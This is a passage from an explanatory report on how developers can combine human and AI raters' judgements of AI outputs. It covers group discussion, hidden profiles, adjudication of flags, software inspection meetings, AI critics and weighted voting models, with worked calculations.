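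The researchers had usable data from all five members of 280 groups. The average of four group estimates, which drew on 20 people, had 49% less error than the average of the initial estimates from all 1,400 people. On questions that the groups had not discussed, a second attempt reduced the crowd's error by less than 3%.

Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, so it cannot remove a bias that most people share. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, the groups' agreed estimates were less biased than the averages of their members' first guesses. They were also more accurate than the results of seven formulas for combining those guesses, including the median and an average weighted by confidence. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 people in a laboratory, participants rated sharing arguments as the most important part of reaching agreement.

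Discussion made estimates within each group more similar but increased the differences between groups. When the researchers averaged one person's revised estimate from each of five groups, the result was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's initial estimates. A developer with 15 raters might do better with five separate panels of three than with one large discussion, because a persuasive mistake would then affect only one panel.

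These results are only indirect evidence about whether a lone correct rater prevails, however. A group can improve its estimate of a tower's height even when none of its members knew the correct figure. The estimate can also get a few metres closer without being correct, whereas a verdict on a dose is either right or wrong.

### Hidden profiles

In the Wason task, every member sees all four cards, whereas raters of a long output may each notice different things. Suppose three raters compare two answers, A and B, and every error in them is equally serious. All three raters notice the two errors in B. Answer A has three errors, but each rater has checked a different part of it and found only one.

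| | Errors found in A | Errors found in B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | a wrong date | two | A |
| Rater 2 | a wrong dose | two | A |
| Rater 3 | a wrong name | two | A |
| All findings together | three | two | B |

All three raters vote for the worse answer. No aggregation rule that uses only their preferences can correct this, because none of them prefers B, the better answer. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, in which the facts known only to individual members favour a different choice from the facts everyone shares. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in 1985 to test whether groups pool what their members know.

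Groups mostly fail to do so, because they spend more time on facts that everyone already has. Part of the reason is probability. Suppose each rater mentions each error they know of with probability 0.4. An error that all three know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784, while an error that only one knows comes up with probability 0.4. Both errors in B come up about 61% of the time, but all three errors in A come up only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). People also have a social reason to mention shared facts, since a speaker looks competent when colleagues can confirm the point.

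A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod covered 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members each had all the information. Groups did better when they mentioned more of the facts that only one member held.

Raters can share every fact and still reach the wrong answer. Psychologists have estimated that almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if they exchanged everything, because people judge new facts by how well they fit the option they already prefer. Rater 2 might hear about the wrong date and dismiss it as trivial. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) therefore argues that groups need enough discussion and little bias, both when members exchange information and when they weigh it.

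Raters could reduce the problem by listing the errors they found before anyone states a preference. In the example, three short lists would show that A has more errors than B.

### DeliData and ordinary online groups

Many raters work online and alone for modest pay, unlike students who meet in a classroom. *DeliData* (Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, 2021) gave the Wason task to 500 groups under conditions closer to those of raters. Most of the groups came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money. Participants answered alone, discussed the task by text chat for about five to seven minutes, and then answered again. They received $2, plus $1 for a correct answer.

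Across all groups, 11% of participants were right before the discussion and 33% afterwards, still well below the 70% to 80% that Moshman and Geil reported. In a pilot with 18 groups of university volunteers, accuracy rose from 19% to 57%, so differences in the participants and their motivation probably explain part of the gap.

The total of 33% is close to what truth-wins would predict. With individual accuracy of 11%, about 30% of three-person groups should include at least one correct member, and under truth-wins everyone in those groups would end up right. The details show a different process:

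- Where exactly one participant had been right, that person convinced at least one other in only 35% of discussions.
- Among groups that ended with at least one correct answer, 43.8% had started with none.

Many groups therefore got the answer wrong even though a minority of their members had it right, while other groups worked out the answer together. Discussions in which no one knew the answer at first but the group found it contained more reasoning, and fewer solutions proposed without reasons, than discussions in which someone knew it from the start.

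Groups also talked correct members out of their answers in 4% of all discussions. Karadzhov and colleagues describe this as considerably rarer than a change to the right answer. But it can only happen in groups where somebody has the correct answer, and by the estimate above only about 150 of the 500 groups had such a member. Among those groups, the rate would be roughly one in eight.

Few messages expressed disagreement without giving an argument. The researchers classed 2,048 of the 14,003 messages as agreement and 111 as disagreement. They put any message that contained an argument under reasoning, so that larger category includes some objections.

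#### Silence and agreement in 100 of the groups

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) re-analysed 100 of the DeliData groups. About a fifth of participants never wrote a message. This may explain why Karadzhov and colleagues count 1,579 participants in the whole collection, 20% fewer than Shao's 1,974. Their count probably leaves out the silent participants.

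The share of groups that reached full agreement depends on how one counts members who were silent. If people who stopped taking part are counted as keeping the last answer they selected, 24% of the groups ended in full agreement. If only people who posted a message are counted, 57% did. In the 45 groups where everyone posted a message, the figure was 51%.

Under the first method, 11 of the 100 groups fully agreed on the correct cards and 13 fully agreed on incorrect ones. Some annotation projects, such as MemTrace, have annotators discuss unsettled cases until they agree, but agreement after discussion is not by itself evidence that the label is correct.

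A correct flag can also be lost when the rater who saw the error says nothing in the discussion and the project keeps only the panel's final label. Keeping each rater's first judgement takes little effort and would at least show that someone had flagged an error.

### Why discussion succeeds or fails

Discussion worked well in some studies of the Wason task and disappointed in others, so the task alone cannot explain the difference. A better explanation is whether participants exchanged reasons. In the experiments by Trouche and colleagues, a printed argument alone changed many people's minds, while a DeliData participant who wrote only "I think it's E and 7" gave the others nothing to check. Rating projects could require raters who flag an error to name the faulty passage and explain what is wrong with it.

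The effect of committing to an answer before discussion is less clear. Writing a first answer alone keeps raters' judgements independent until they talk and gives a correct minority something to defend. But Trouche, Navajas and Karadzhov and their colleagues all collected first answers, and their groups still differed greatly in how often correct members prevailed. Early commitment can also do harm, because people in a hidden profile cling to the option they first preferred. Raters may do better to commit to the specific errors they found than to an overall verdict.

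The remaining factor is how easily the correct member can show that the answer is right, which depends on the setting as well as the problem. Laughlin and Ellis included ability, motivation and time among their conditions for demonstrability, and paid strangers who have a few minutes to talk in a chat window may lack all three. The correct member may also have to refute a wrong answer as well as prove the right one, as in the stamp problem.

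AI systems can make that refutation harder. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a capable model argue for opposite claims about unfamiliar technologies, and judges decided which claim was true. When panels of similar judges deliberated together, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The reverse happened in diverse panels. The judges included both people and language models, so the result may not apply to purely human panels, but it suggests that a correct answer has less of an advantage when both sides have equally polished arguments.

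### What discussion would do in the worked example

The DeliData figures allow a rough estimate for a panel of three. Suppose the raters first judge an output alone, at the usual rates, and then discuss it and take a majority vote. A lone rater who has found an error needs to convince only one other. If *w* is the probability of doing so, and discussion changes nothing in other cases,

share of errors rejected = 0.216 + 0.441 × *w*.

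The 0.216 covers errors that at least two raters flagged initially, and the 0.441 covers those that exactly one flagged. The same reasoning applies to sound outputs, where other raters may also come to support a lone mistaken flag.

| Lone correct flags that persuade | Lone mistaken flags that persuade | Errors caught, of 200 | Sound outputs rejected, of 800 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
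| 0% (vote without discussion) | 0% | 43 | 6 | 83.7% |
| 35% | 0% | 74 | 6 | 86.8% |
| 35% | 35% | 74 | 44 | 83.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 131 | 6 | 92.6% |

At the DeliData rate of 35%, discussion would catch 31 more errors per 1,000 outputs than a plain majority vote. That is far fewer than the 131 that a one-flag rule catches without discussion, although the one-flag rule also rejects 114 sound outputs. If raters are persuaded by mistaken flags as often as by correct ones, discussion makes the panel more sensitive but slightly less accurate overall. Its advantage over a lower threshold depends on correct flags being more persuasive than mistaken ones.

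A developer can measure both rates by planting gold items in the discussions and recording what happens to lone flags. A figure from logic puzzles is only a guess at how raters would treat a subtle error in a medical answer or a piece of code. The rates are worth measuring before adopting discussion widely, because discussion takes a lot of rater time. In the software study by Zhuge and colleagues, debate took the experts about half as long again as their separate work.

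### Language models as substitutes for raters

Testing a discussion procedure on raters simulated by language models would be much cheaper than recruiting people. Shao tested whether such simulations behave like human groups. For each person in the 100 DeliData groups, Shao created an AI agent and gave it that person's initial answer. The agents then discussed the task with each other. Most runs used one DeepSeek model in two modes, an ordinary chat mode and a mode that reasons at greater length.

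The agents agreed far more often than the people had. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person spoke:

| | Groups in full agreement |
|---|---|
| People | 51.1% |
| Agents in chat mode | 85.2% |
| Agents in reasoning mode | 95.6% |

Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data, but a separate comparison using the answers people actually submitted gave almost the same gaps. The agents almost never stayed silent, which may partly explain the gaps. They also gave up their assigned answers easily, with only 35% in chat mode and 17% in reasoning mode keeping them throughout.

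In reasoning mode on the original task, 84% of groups agreed on the right answer, probably because the agents were each solving a familiar puzzle on their own. They reached the same answer in 91% of groups even when they could not see each other's messages. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", 98.7% of groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. The new wording was less natural, which may have made the task harder. In chat mode, the agents depended much more on one another. Letting them see each other's messages raised full agreement on the original task from 31% to 87%, and agreement on a wrong answer from 5% to 32%.

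A developer who relied on such a simulation would underestimate how often human raters stay silent or keep a minority view. Depending on the mode and the wording of the task, the same simulation could make discussion seem to reliably find the truth or spread a mistake. The evidence comes mainly from one model and one puzzle, although a second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did. Subtracting a fixed amount of agreement would not correct the results, because in a small trial with five groups of students discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, a question with no correct answer, the agents converged less than the people.

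## Adjudication: checking the reasons for a flag

In adjudication, raters work separately, and anyone who flags an output has to say what is wrong with it. An *adjudicator* then examines the claim and decides whether the flag stands. A rater who has found an error therefore doesn't have to win over colleagues who have already approved the output, as they would in a discussion. One correct rater is enough if the adjudicator can recognise that the claim is true, which is as close as a developer can come to truth-wins without an answer key.

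### The procedure

1. Several raters judge each output without seeing one another's verdicts.
2. A rater who flags an output points to the faulty passage, explains the error and, where possible, gives a way to check it, such as a source, a calculation or a test.
3. The developer accepts every output that nobody flagged.
4. The adjudicator reads each remaining output together with the stated reasons, and upholds or dismisses each flag.
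5. The developer rejects an output if at least one flag stands.

Checking a flag is usually easier than searching an answer for errors, because the adjudicator knows where to look. In the overdose example, a rater has to suspect one figure among all the statements in a long answer, while the adjudicator only has to compare that figure with published guidance. A project can therefore give the adjudicator more time per case or hire someone more expensive.

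Raters can also flag more freely than under a one-flag rule, because a mistaken flag takes up some of the adjudicator's time but doesn't necessarily cause a sound output to be rejected.

### Adjudication in the worked example

With three raters, 65.7% of erroneous outputs and 14.3% of sound ones get at least one flag. The adjudicator therefore reviews about 131 erroneous and 114 sound outputs in every 1,000, or roughly 25%.

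Let *u* be the probability that the adjudicator upholds a flag on an erroneous output, and *v* the probability that the adjudicator upholds one on a sound output. With *n* raters,

share of errors rejected = *u* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ),

share of sound outputs rejected = *v* × (1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ).

A perfect adjudicator (*u* = 1, *v* = 0) rejects 65.7% of errors and no sound outputs. An adjudicator who upholds 80% of true flags and 20% of false ones rejects 0.8 × 0.657 ≈ 53% of errors and 0.2 × 0.143 ≈ 3% of sound outputs.

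| Procedure | Errors caught, of 200 | Sound outputs rejected, of 800 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43 | 6 | 83.7% |
| Reject on any flag | 131 | 114 | 81.7% |
| Perfect adjudicator | 131 | 0 | 93.1% |
| Adjudicator who upholds 80% of true flags and 20% of false ones | 105 | 23 | 88.2% |
| Adjudicator who upholds half of all flags, true or false | 66 | 57 | 80.9% |

Even the fallible adjudicator in the fourth row catches more than twice as many errors as a majority vote, but adjudication is not always better than rejecting on any flag. This adjudicator rescues 91 sound outputs but wrongly dismisses 26 correct flags, which is worthwhile only if missing an error is less than about 3.5 times as bad as losing a sound output. If it is five times as bad, the mistakes cause 497 units of harm with the adjudicator and 457 with rejection on any flag.

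The number of flags still matters after the adjudicator has ruled. A dismissal by this adjudicator multiplies the odds of an error by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If two of three raters flagged the output, a dismissal lowers the odds from 6.6 to 1.7, which is still a 62% chance of an error. It would be better to reject outputs with two or more flags and adjudicate only those with one. That catches 114 errors, rejects 27 sound outputs, and cuts the adjudicator's caseload from about 245 to 196. The calculation assumes that the adjudicator's mistakes are independent of the raters'. If two raters and the adjudicator would all misread an output in the same way, two flags are weaker evidence of an error than calculated here.

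Adding raters brings more errors to the adjudicator, but the final detection rate cannot exceed *u*. If all errors were equally noticeable, ten raters would flag 97% of them, and the fallible adjudicator would uphold 78%. The adjudicator would also have to check more than half of all outputs and would reject 8% of the sound ones.

A rater may flag an erroneous output but object to a correct sentence and miss the real error. Rules that count flags still count this one, but an adjudicator who examines only the stated reason will dismiss it, and a correct flag will be lost. Records for gold items should therefore show whether raters found the actual error as well as whether they flagged the output.

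### Errors that are easy or hard to confirm

The value of *u* depends on how clearly the error can be shown. Some kinds of error leave the adjudicator little to decide, while others are a matter of opinion.

| Kind of error | How an adjudicator can check it | Why the check may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code that does not work | Run a test | The test may demand something the task did not |
| A false statement of fact | Consult a reliable source | Sources may disagree or be out of date |
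| An ignored instruction | Compare the output with the instruction | The instruction may be vague |
| A weak step in an argument | Work through the argument | The adjudicator may not be able to follow it |
| An omission | Decide whether the reader needed the missing point | There is no faulty passage to examine |
| Poor professional judgement | Rely on expertise | Another expert may disagree |

Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* when they built ReaLMistake, a test set for automatic error detectors. They chose four kinds of error that people could label objectively: invalid reasoning, failure to follow an explicit requirement, unfaithfulness to a supplied text, and false statements of fact. They avoided tasks such as summarisation, where people cannot settle whether a summary includes the right content. Although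 the chosen errors were easy to confirm, they were common and slow to find. On the three tasks they designed, OpenAI's GPT-4 made at least one such error in about 62% of its answers, and 14 faculty members and graduate students spent 90 hours labelling 900 answers.

When nobody can prove or disprove a suspected error, the label depends on whether the project requires proof to keep a flag or to remove it. If keeping a flag requires proof, the final labels will record wrong doses and broken code but leave out many weak arguments and omissions. If removing a flag requires proof, a rater with eccentric standards can get an output labelled as wrong whenever nobody can refute the objection. Adjudicators could instead mark such cases as unresolved, so that a developer can at least see how many there are.

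The burden of proof can reasonably differ between kinds of error. When an answer cites a study that nobody can find, the failed search is good evidence that the study does not exist. It would be unsafe to reject a claimed side effect of a medicine on the same grounds, because the effect could be unusual but real.

### Adjudicating medical chatbot answers

Cecil and Freedman tried a version of this procedure on 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The answers came from Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1. They had told GPT-4.1 to slip a factual error into each of its 140 answers.

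Eight medical experts, six students in medical training and six AI researchers did the first round of annotation. They rated each answer as a whole, then went through it section by section, usually a paragraph or list item at a time. The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that at least two annotators had seen and that all of them agreed made some claim. Annotators disagreed about whether 402 of these sections contained an error. They agreed on the other 1,339, and judged only six of those to contain one.

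Separately, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge each section and give a short reason. They then assembled 834 sections for adjudication:

- 402 on which the annotators disagreed;
- 389 that only the AI judge had flagged;
- 35 from answers with a deliberate error that nobody had found;
- 8 that the annotators had flagged and the AI judge had passed.

Two groups of adjudicators reviewed these sections. The medical experts, 21 general practitioners, relied on what they already knew. The 156 fact-checkers had passed a skills test and had to find published evidence. Both groups also read the comments left by annotators and the AI judge. The doctors found errors in 692 sections and none in 120, and they split on the remaining 22. The fact-checkers found errors in 596 and none in 172, and they split on 66.

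#### Few false alarms and many misses

Cecil and Freedman combined the adjudicated sections with those on which everyone had agreed, and measured individual annotators and the AI judge against the combined set.

| Who is measured | Standard | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single annotator | Adjudicated by doctors | 87% | 21% |
| Single annotator | Adjudicated by fact-checkers | 75% | 20% |
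| AI judge | Adjudicated by doctors | 90% | 71% |
| AI judge | Adjudicated by fact-checkers | 90% | 80% |
| AI judge | Unanimous annotators, no adjudication | 2% | 83% |

When an annotator flagged a section, the doctors usually agreed, but annotators flagged only about a fifth of the errors. If three such annotators worked independently, a majority vote would catch about 11% of errors, while accepting a flag from any one of them would catch about 51%.

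The last row shows how much a label set can distort a later evaluation. Measured only against sections on which the annotators were unanimous, the AI judge found five of the six errors but seemed to raise about fifty false alarms for every correct flag. After adjudication, nine in ten of its flags were correct. The judge's answers were the same in both cases. A developer who used the unanimous labels would have discarded a useful detector because those labels were missing most of the errors.

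Even the medical experts among the first-round annotators missed most errors, with a recall of 12%, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The comparison is loose because the groups did not see the same sections. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical experts could rely on memory, which Cecil and Freedman suggest may explain the difference.

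Raters missed even more errors when they judged whole answers. Among answers of one or two sections in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate". This is a good reason to have raters check an output piece by piece before they give a verdict.

#### How far the adjudicators can be trusted

These recall figures depend on the adjudicated labels, which have three weaknesses.

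With few exceptions, an adjudicator checked only flagged sections. A section that every annotator and the AI judge passed counted as sound. Some errors were probably missed this way, in which case the true recall of both people and AI is lower than the table shows.

The comments may have led adjudicators to find too many errors. Each doctor judged whether a section contained an error before responding to the comments. At that point, 65% of judgements were "error", 22% were "no error", and 12% were that the doctor would need to do research. Doctors who had not already found an error could then reconsider. About a third of the "no error" judgements changed to "error", and so did nearly all of the "need to do research" judgements. Almost a quarter of the doctors' findings of error came from this reconsideration.

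That step did not really test whether the comments were correct, because the question began "Assuming the comments are correct". A doctor could answer that there was an error without believing the comment. Cecil and Freedman themselves warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could sway an adjudicator. An adjudication form should ask whether the comment is true.

Adjudicators also disagreed with one another. On the 114 sections that two doctors judged, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time. But the doctors said "error" in about 89% of these verdicts, and two people who did so at random would agree about 80% of the time. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of their 203 shared sections, where chance alone would give about 62%. Agreement was this weak partly because nearly all the sections in the pool already looked suspicious, which left few clear cases to agree on. Even so, a second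 doctor's verdict would often have changed the label, and most sections had a verdict from only one doctor.

The reason for a flag seems to have affected the fact-checkers' verdicts more than the doctors'. By the study's percentages, the fact-checkers found an error in about 92% of sections where a comment concerned a number, but in about 65% where a comment concerned missing information. The doctors found errors in about 95% and 91%, respectively. A fact-checker can look up a dose but is unlikely to find a source listing what a chatbot should have included. The two groups of sections overlap because some sections had comments of several kinds.

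A developer could measure an adjudicator's tendency to agree by adding invented flags to sound outputs and counting how many the adjudicator upholds. This gives a direct estimate of *v*, which real disputes alone cannot provide.

#### The MedExpert check

To find out whether their own annotators were unusually careless, Cecil and Freedman applied the method to MedExpert, an existing collection of chatbot answers about pregnancy, maternal health and young adults' mental health. They gave medical adjudicators 124 sections where their AI judge disagreed with the published labels.

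| Who had flagged the section | Sections | Error confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI judge | 65 | 51 | 78% |
| Only the original annotators | 59 | 32 | 54% |

The published labels therefore missed at least 51 errors by the adjudicators' standard, and the AI judge missed 32 errors that people had found. The adjudicators dismissed nearly half of the flags that came only from people, which suggests that they weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read.

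The errors varied in importance. A wrong claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from the womb, could have led to harm. Errors about the use of stirrups during the procedure or the classification of a cheese mattered less. MedExpert's creators had focused on errors that could cause clinical harm, and its annotators may have skipped some trivial ones on purpose, so Cecil and Freedman do not present their result as an audit of MedExpert.

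### Software inspection

Software engineers have divided work in the same way for decades. In the inspections that Fagan described at IBM in 1976, several reviewers first each study a document or a piece of code on their own. They then meet to go through it together, and the author repairs the defects they report.

The meetings take a lot of time. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995), in *A Review of Software Inspections*, estimated that one release of AT&T's telephone switching software needed about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people, and that these added 10 weeks to a 60-week schedule. Many engineers accepted this because they believed a group would find defects that none of its members would find alone.

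#### What meetings add

McCarthy, Porter and colleagues report in *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* that two studies at AT&T disagreed about how many defects first come up at inspection meetings. In 20 inspections of software designs, only about 5% of the defects did. In more than 100 inspections of code, 33% did, although many of those meetings found nothing new. McCarthy and colleagues checked the notes from the code inspections and found that only 30% of the new defects they could trace had followed a visible discussion. Reviewers may have found many of the others just because the meeting gave them a second look at the code.

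The researchers tested this idea in 1995 with 21 graduate students in teams of three. Each team inspected two specifications, which together contained 68 known faults. Every inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours. The teams used one of three methods:

| First phase | Second phase | Known faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Read alone to become familiar with the document | Meet to find faults | 19% |
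| Search alone for faults | Meet to collect faults and find more | 23% |
| Search alone for faults | Search alone again | 46% |

In one team that never met, each reviewer listed at most six of the 26 known faults in a specification. Their combined list had 11 because they found partly different faults.

The result comes from only 13 inspections by students, and McCarthy and colleagues treated it as preliminary. The comparison also favours the teams that did not meet, because it counts known faults and ignores false alarms. Those teams got credit for every true fault on any member's list, as if a perfect adjudicator had checked the lists.

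*Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (Johnson and Tjahjono, 1998) measured false alarms in an experiment that compared reviews with and without meetings, using 24 groups of three. Reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they were significantly better at removing false alarms. Participants also preferred them. In *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, Porter and Johnson reanalysed this experiment and one of Porter's own within a common framework and found striking similarities between the results. An article in Communications of the ACM quotes their conclusion that meetings were "neither more effective nor less effective" than a collection of individuals.

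On this evidence, meetings are useful for checking reported defects but poor for finding new ones. An adjudicator can do the checking without a meeting.

#### Defects that meetings lose

A meeting can also lose a correct flag. *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance* compared the defects that members of 31 inspection teams had listed individually with those the teams reported after meeting. The combined individual lists contained significantly more defects at every level of severity. The fewer inspectors had noticed a defect on their own, the more likely the team was to leave it out, so defects that only one inspector had found were the most likely to be lost.

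The size of the loss varies. In the student experiment by McCarthy and colleagues, teams that searched first and then met lost only about 5% of the faults their members had found. Porter and colleagues list several ways meetings go wrong, including pressure to follow the majority, fear of raising a point that seems stupid, and domination by one person. All three would most affect someone who had noticed a fault that nobody else had.

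Engineers have tried several ways to keep the separate findings. Votta proposed replacing the meeting with "depositions", in which the author of the work sees each reviewer individually. In *N-fold inspection*, several teams inspect the same document independently, and one moderator merges their reports and removes duplicates. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992), nine teams looked for faults that the researchers had planted in a requirements document. It confirmed earlier findings that a single inspection detects few of the faults in such documents and that pooling several teams' findings helps.

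Rating projects can copy the moderator's role fairly directly. Before an adjudicator sees the flags, someone has to identify those that describe the same error, such as "wrong dose" and "ten times the safe amount". Otherwise the adjudicator will waste time and may count one error twice.

### AI critics as a source of flags

A language model can also supply flags by acting as an *AI critic*, which reads an output and writes down what it finds wrong. The developer can send the critic's claims to the adjudicator along with the raters' claims, as Cecil and Freedman did with GPT-5.

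The idea drew wide attention in 2024, when OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model it had trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that the critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

Kamoi and colleagues found that the models then available, even GPT-4 and Claude 3, missed most errors in the ReaLMistake test set when used as critics without special training, and performed far worse than people. Majority votes among models did not help, and small changes in the instructions altered the results. Some models correctly flagged an answer as containing an error but gave a wrong explanation, so an adjudicator who checks the explanation may dismiss a true flag.

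GPT-5's 71% recall on medical answers shows how much had changed by 2026, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. That figure slightly overstates GPT-5's recall, because its flags had helped to decide which sections were adjudicated. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same instructions and measured it against the doctors' labels, its median recall was 67% and its precision 82%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had 59% recall and 83% precision. The precision figures may be too low, because some of the apparent false alarms may have been real errors that no adjudicator had reviewed.

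A critic is most useful if it catches errors the raters miss. Suppose a developer adds a critic to the panel in the worked example, and it flags 60% of erroneous outputs and 10% of sound ones, independently of the three raters. At least one of the four would flag 86% of errors, up from 65.7%. The adjudicator who upholds 80% of true flags and 20% of false ones would then reject 69% of errors and 4.6% of sound outputs. The caseload would rise from about 245 to 355 per 1,000 outputs. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a model may well miss the same plausible falsehoods that people do.

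#### Invented errors and over-reliance

An AI critic can write a fluent explanation of an error that does not exist. If the adjudicator in the example upheld half, rather than a fifth, of the false flags raised only by the critic, the number of sound outputs rejected would rise from 37 to 57 per 1,000. The doctors who changed their verdicts after reading comments show that this is a realistic worry, although people wrote some of those comments.

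The remedy, as with human flags, is to require evidence that the adjudicator can check without trusting the critic. A comment that a dose is too high, for example, should name the guideline, and the adjudicator should open the guideline itself. Hiding whether a comment came from a person or a model may also help, though a model's distinctive writing style could reveal the source.

Raters who read the critic's comments first may also rely on them too much, checking only the passages it mentions and approving the rest. In the extreme case, where they flag nothing beyond what the critic found, a panel of four would detect at most the critic's own 60% of errors, instead of 86%. It is safer to collect the raters' flags before anyone sees the critic's. Even when a critic finds 71% of errors, the MedExpert check shows that people working without it catch some of those it misses.

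## Weighting raters when the right answer is unknown

Adjudication takes someone's time for every flag. A developer can save that time by weighting votes so that a good rater's flag outweighs poor raters' approvals, but it is hard to tell which raters are good. The developer can test raters on known errors, infer their quality from patterns of agreement, ask how sure they are, or ask them to predict what their colleagues will say. Each method can let a correct minority outweigh the majority, but each can also fail when most raters miss the same error.

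### Weights from gold items

Suppose a developer knows that a rater is right with probability *p*. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the standard weight for that rater's vote:

*w* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

The developer weights each rater's judgement by the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater is right, then chooses the answer with the larger total weight. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer mistakes if the raters judge independently and the two answers are equally common. A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of 0. One who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2, which is more than the combined weight of five raters who are each right 60% of the time.

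Weighting raters by a single accuracy figure can mislead when errors are subtle. Suppose an expert joins two ordinary raters from the worked example. The expert flags 90% of erroneous outputs and 5% of sound ones, and so is right on 94% of outputs, compared with 82% for each colleague. The formula gives the expert a weight of 2.75 and each colleague 1.52. If only the expert flags an output, the other two outvote the expert by 3.03 to 2.75.

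The weights fail here because they treat a flag and an approval from the same rater as equally informative. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) distinguishes "one-coin" models, which give each rater one accuracy, from "two-coin" models, which give each rater two rates. With two rates, a developer can use the earlier odds calculation for flags. The expert's flag multiplies the odds of an error by 18, and the two approvals together multiply them by 0.54. Starting from odds of 0.25, that gives a 71% chance of an error.

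If missed errors and false flags are equally bad, the best rule for this panel is to follow the expert. In a batch of 1,000 outputs with 200 errors, the expert catches 180 errors and wrongly rejects 40 sound outputs, while a majority vote of all three raters catches 94 and wrongly rejects 6.

#### How many gold items a developer needs

Gold items give only estimates of each rater's rates. If a rater flags 6 of 20 gold errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 15% to 50%. If the rater flags 30 of 100, the range narrows to between 22% and 40%.

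False-flag rates cause a different problem because they are small. A rater who flags none of 40 sound gold items has an estimated false-flag rate of zero. Taken literally, that estimate means the rater's flags are never wrong, so one flag would override any number of approvals. Passonneau and Carpenter avoid estimates of exactly zero by adding a small fraction to every count in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*.

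Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight for raters with few test results, the measured accuracy minus one half. This weight never becomes infinite, but it gives an outstanding rater less influence. Under the logarithmic formula, a rater who is right 99% of the time gets about 11 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, compared with about 5 times under the cautious formula. A developer with few gold items may therefore have to choose between giving a lucky rater too much weight and giving an expert too little.

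#### FindTheFlaws as a source of known errors

Finding and confirming subtle errors takes experts a long time, so a developer may want to use an existing set. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) offer one in *FindTheFlaws*, which covers medicine, mathematics, science, coding, law and the invented language Lojban. The items they consider reliable include 222 solutions to medical questions, 382 to difficult science questions and 190 to mathematics questions. For law, surgery and Lojban, experts labelled individual sentences, including 2,282 on surgery.

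The researchers made the collection to test methods of supervising AI, but a developer could mix its items into raters' ordinary work. Most of the flawed solutions come with a note of where or what the error is, so the developer can check whether raters found the actual error.

Good performance on these items may not carry over to the errors that matter most. The flaws are serious enough to make a solution's final answer wrong, whereas a subtle error may leave the main conclusion intact. For the sentence-level items, Recchia and colleagues use the experts' majority verdict as the label and leave out sentences without a majority. If one expert in three noticed a flaw and the other two called the sentence correct, the label would be "correct", and a rater who spotted the same flaw would lose credit for it.

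### The Dawid–Skene model

A developer without gold items can try to estimate the labels and the raters' error rates together. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a method for doing this with patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Applied to flags, it works as follows:

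1. Give every output a provisional label, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and calculate each rater's detection rate and false-flag rate from them.
3. Use those rates and the estimated share of erroneous outputs to calculate, by Bayes' rule, the probability that each output contains an error.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with these probabilities in place of the provisional labels until the figures stop changing.

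Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of how the third step can overrule a majority. Suppose 20% of items contain an error and three raters have the following rates.

| Rater | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Flag |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Flag |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | Approve |

The probability that the item contains an error and receives these verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. The probability that it is sound and receives the same verdicts is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The item therefore has only an 11% chance of containing an error, although two of the three raters flagged it. Raters 1 and 2 flag so many sound items that their flags are weak evidence of an error, while rater 3 seldom misses one.

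The method has worked well when most raters are reasonably competent. In *SkillAggregation*, Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2024) used it to combine the verdicts of up to ten small language models on whether answers were correct and which of two answers people preferred. The method beat majority voting on all three tasks, but for two of them the researchers had first used a small labelled sample to remove models that did little better than guessing.

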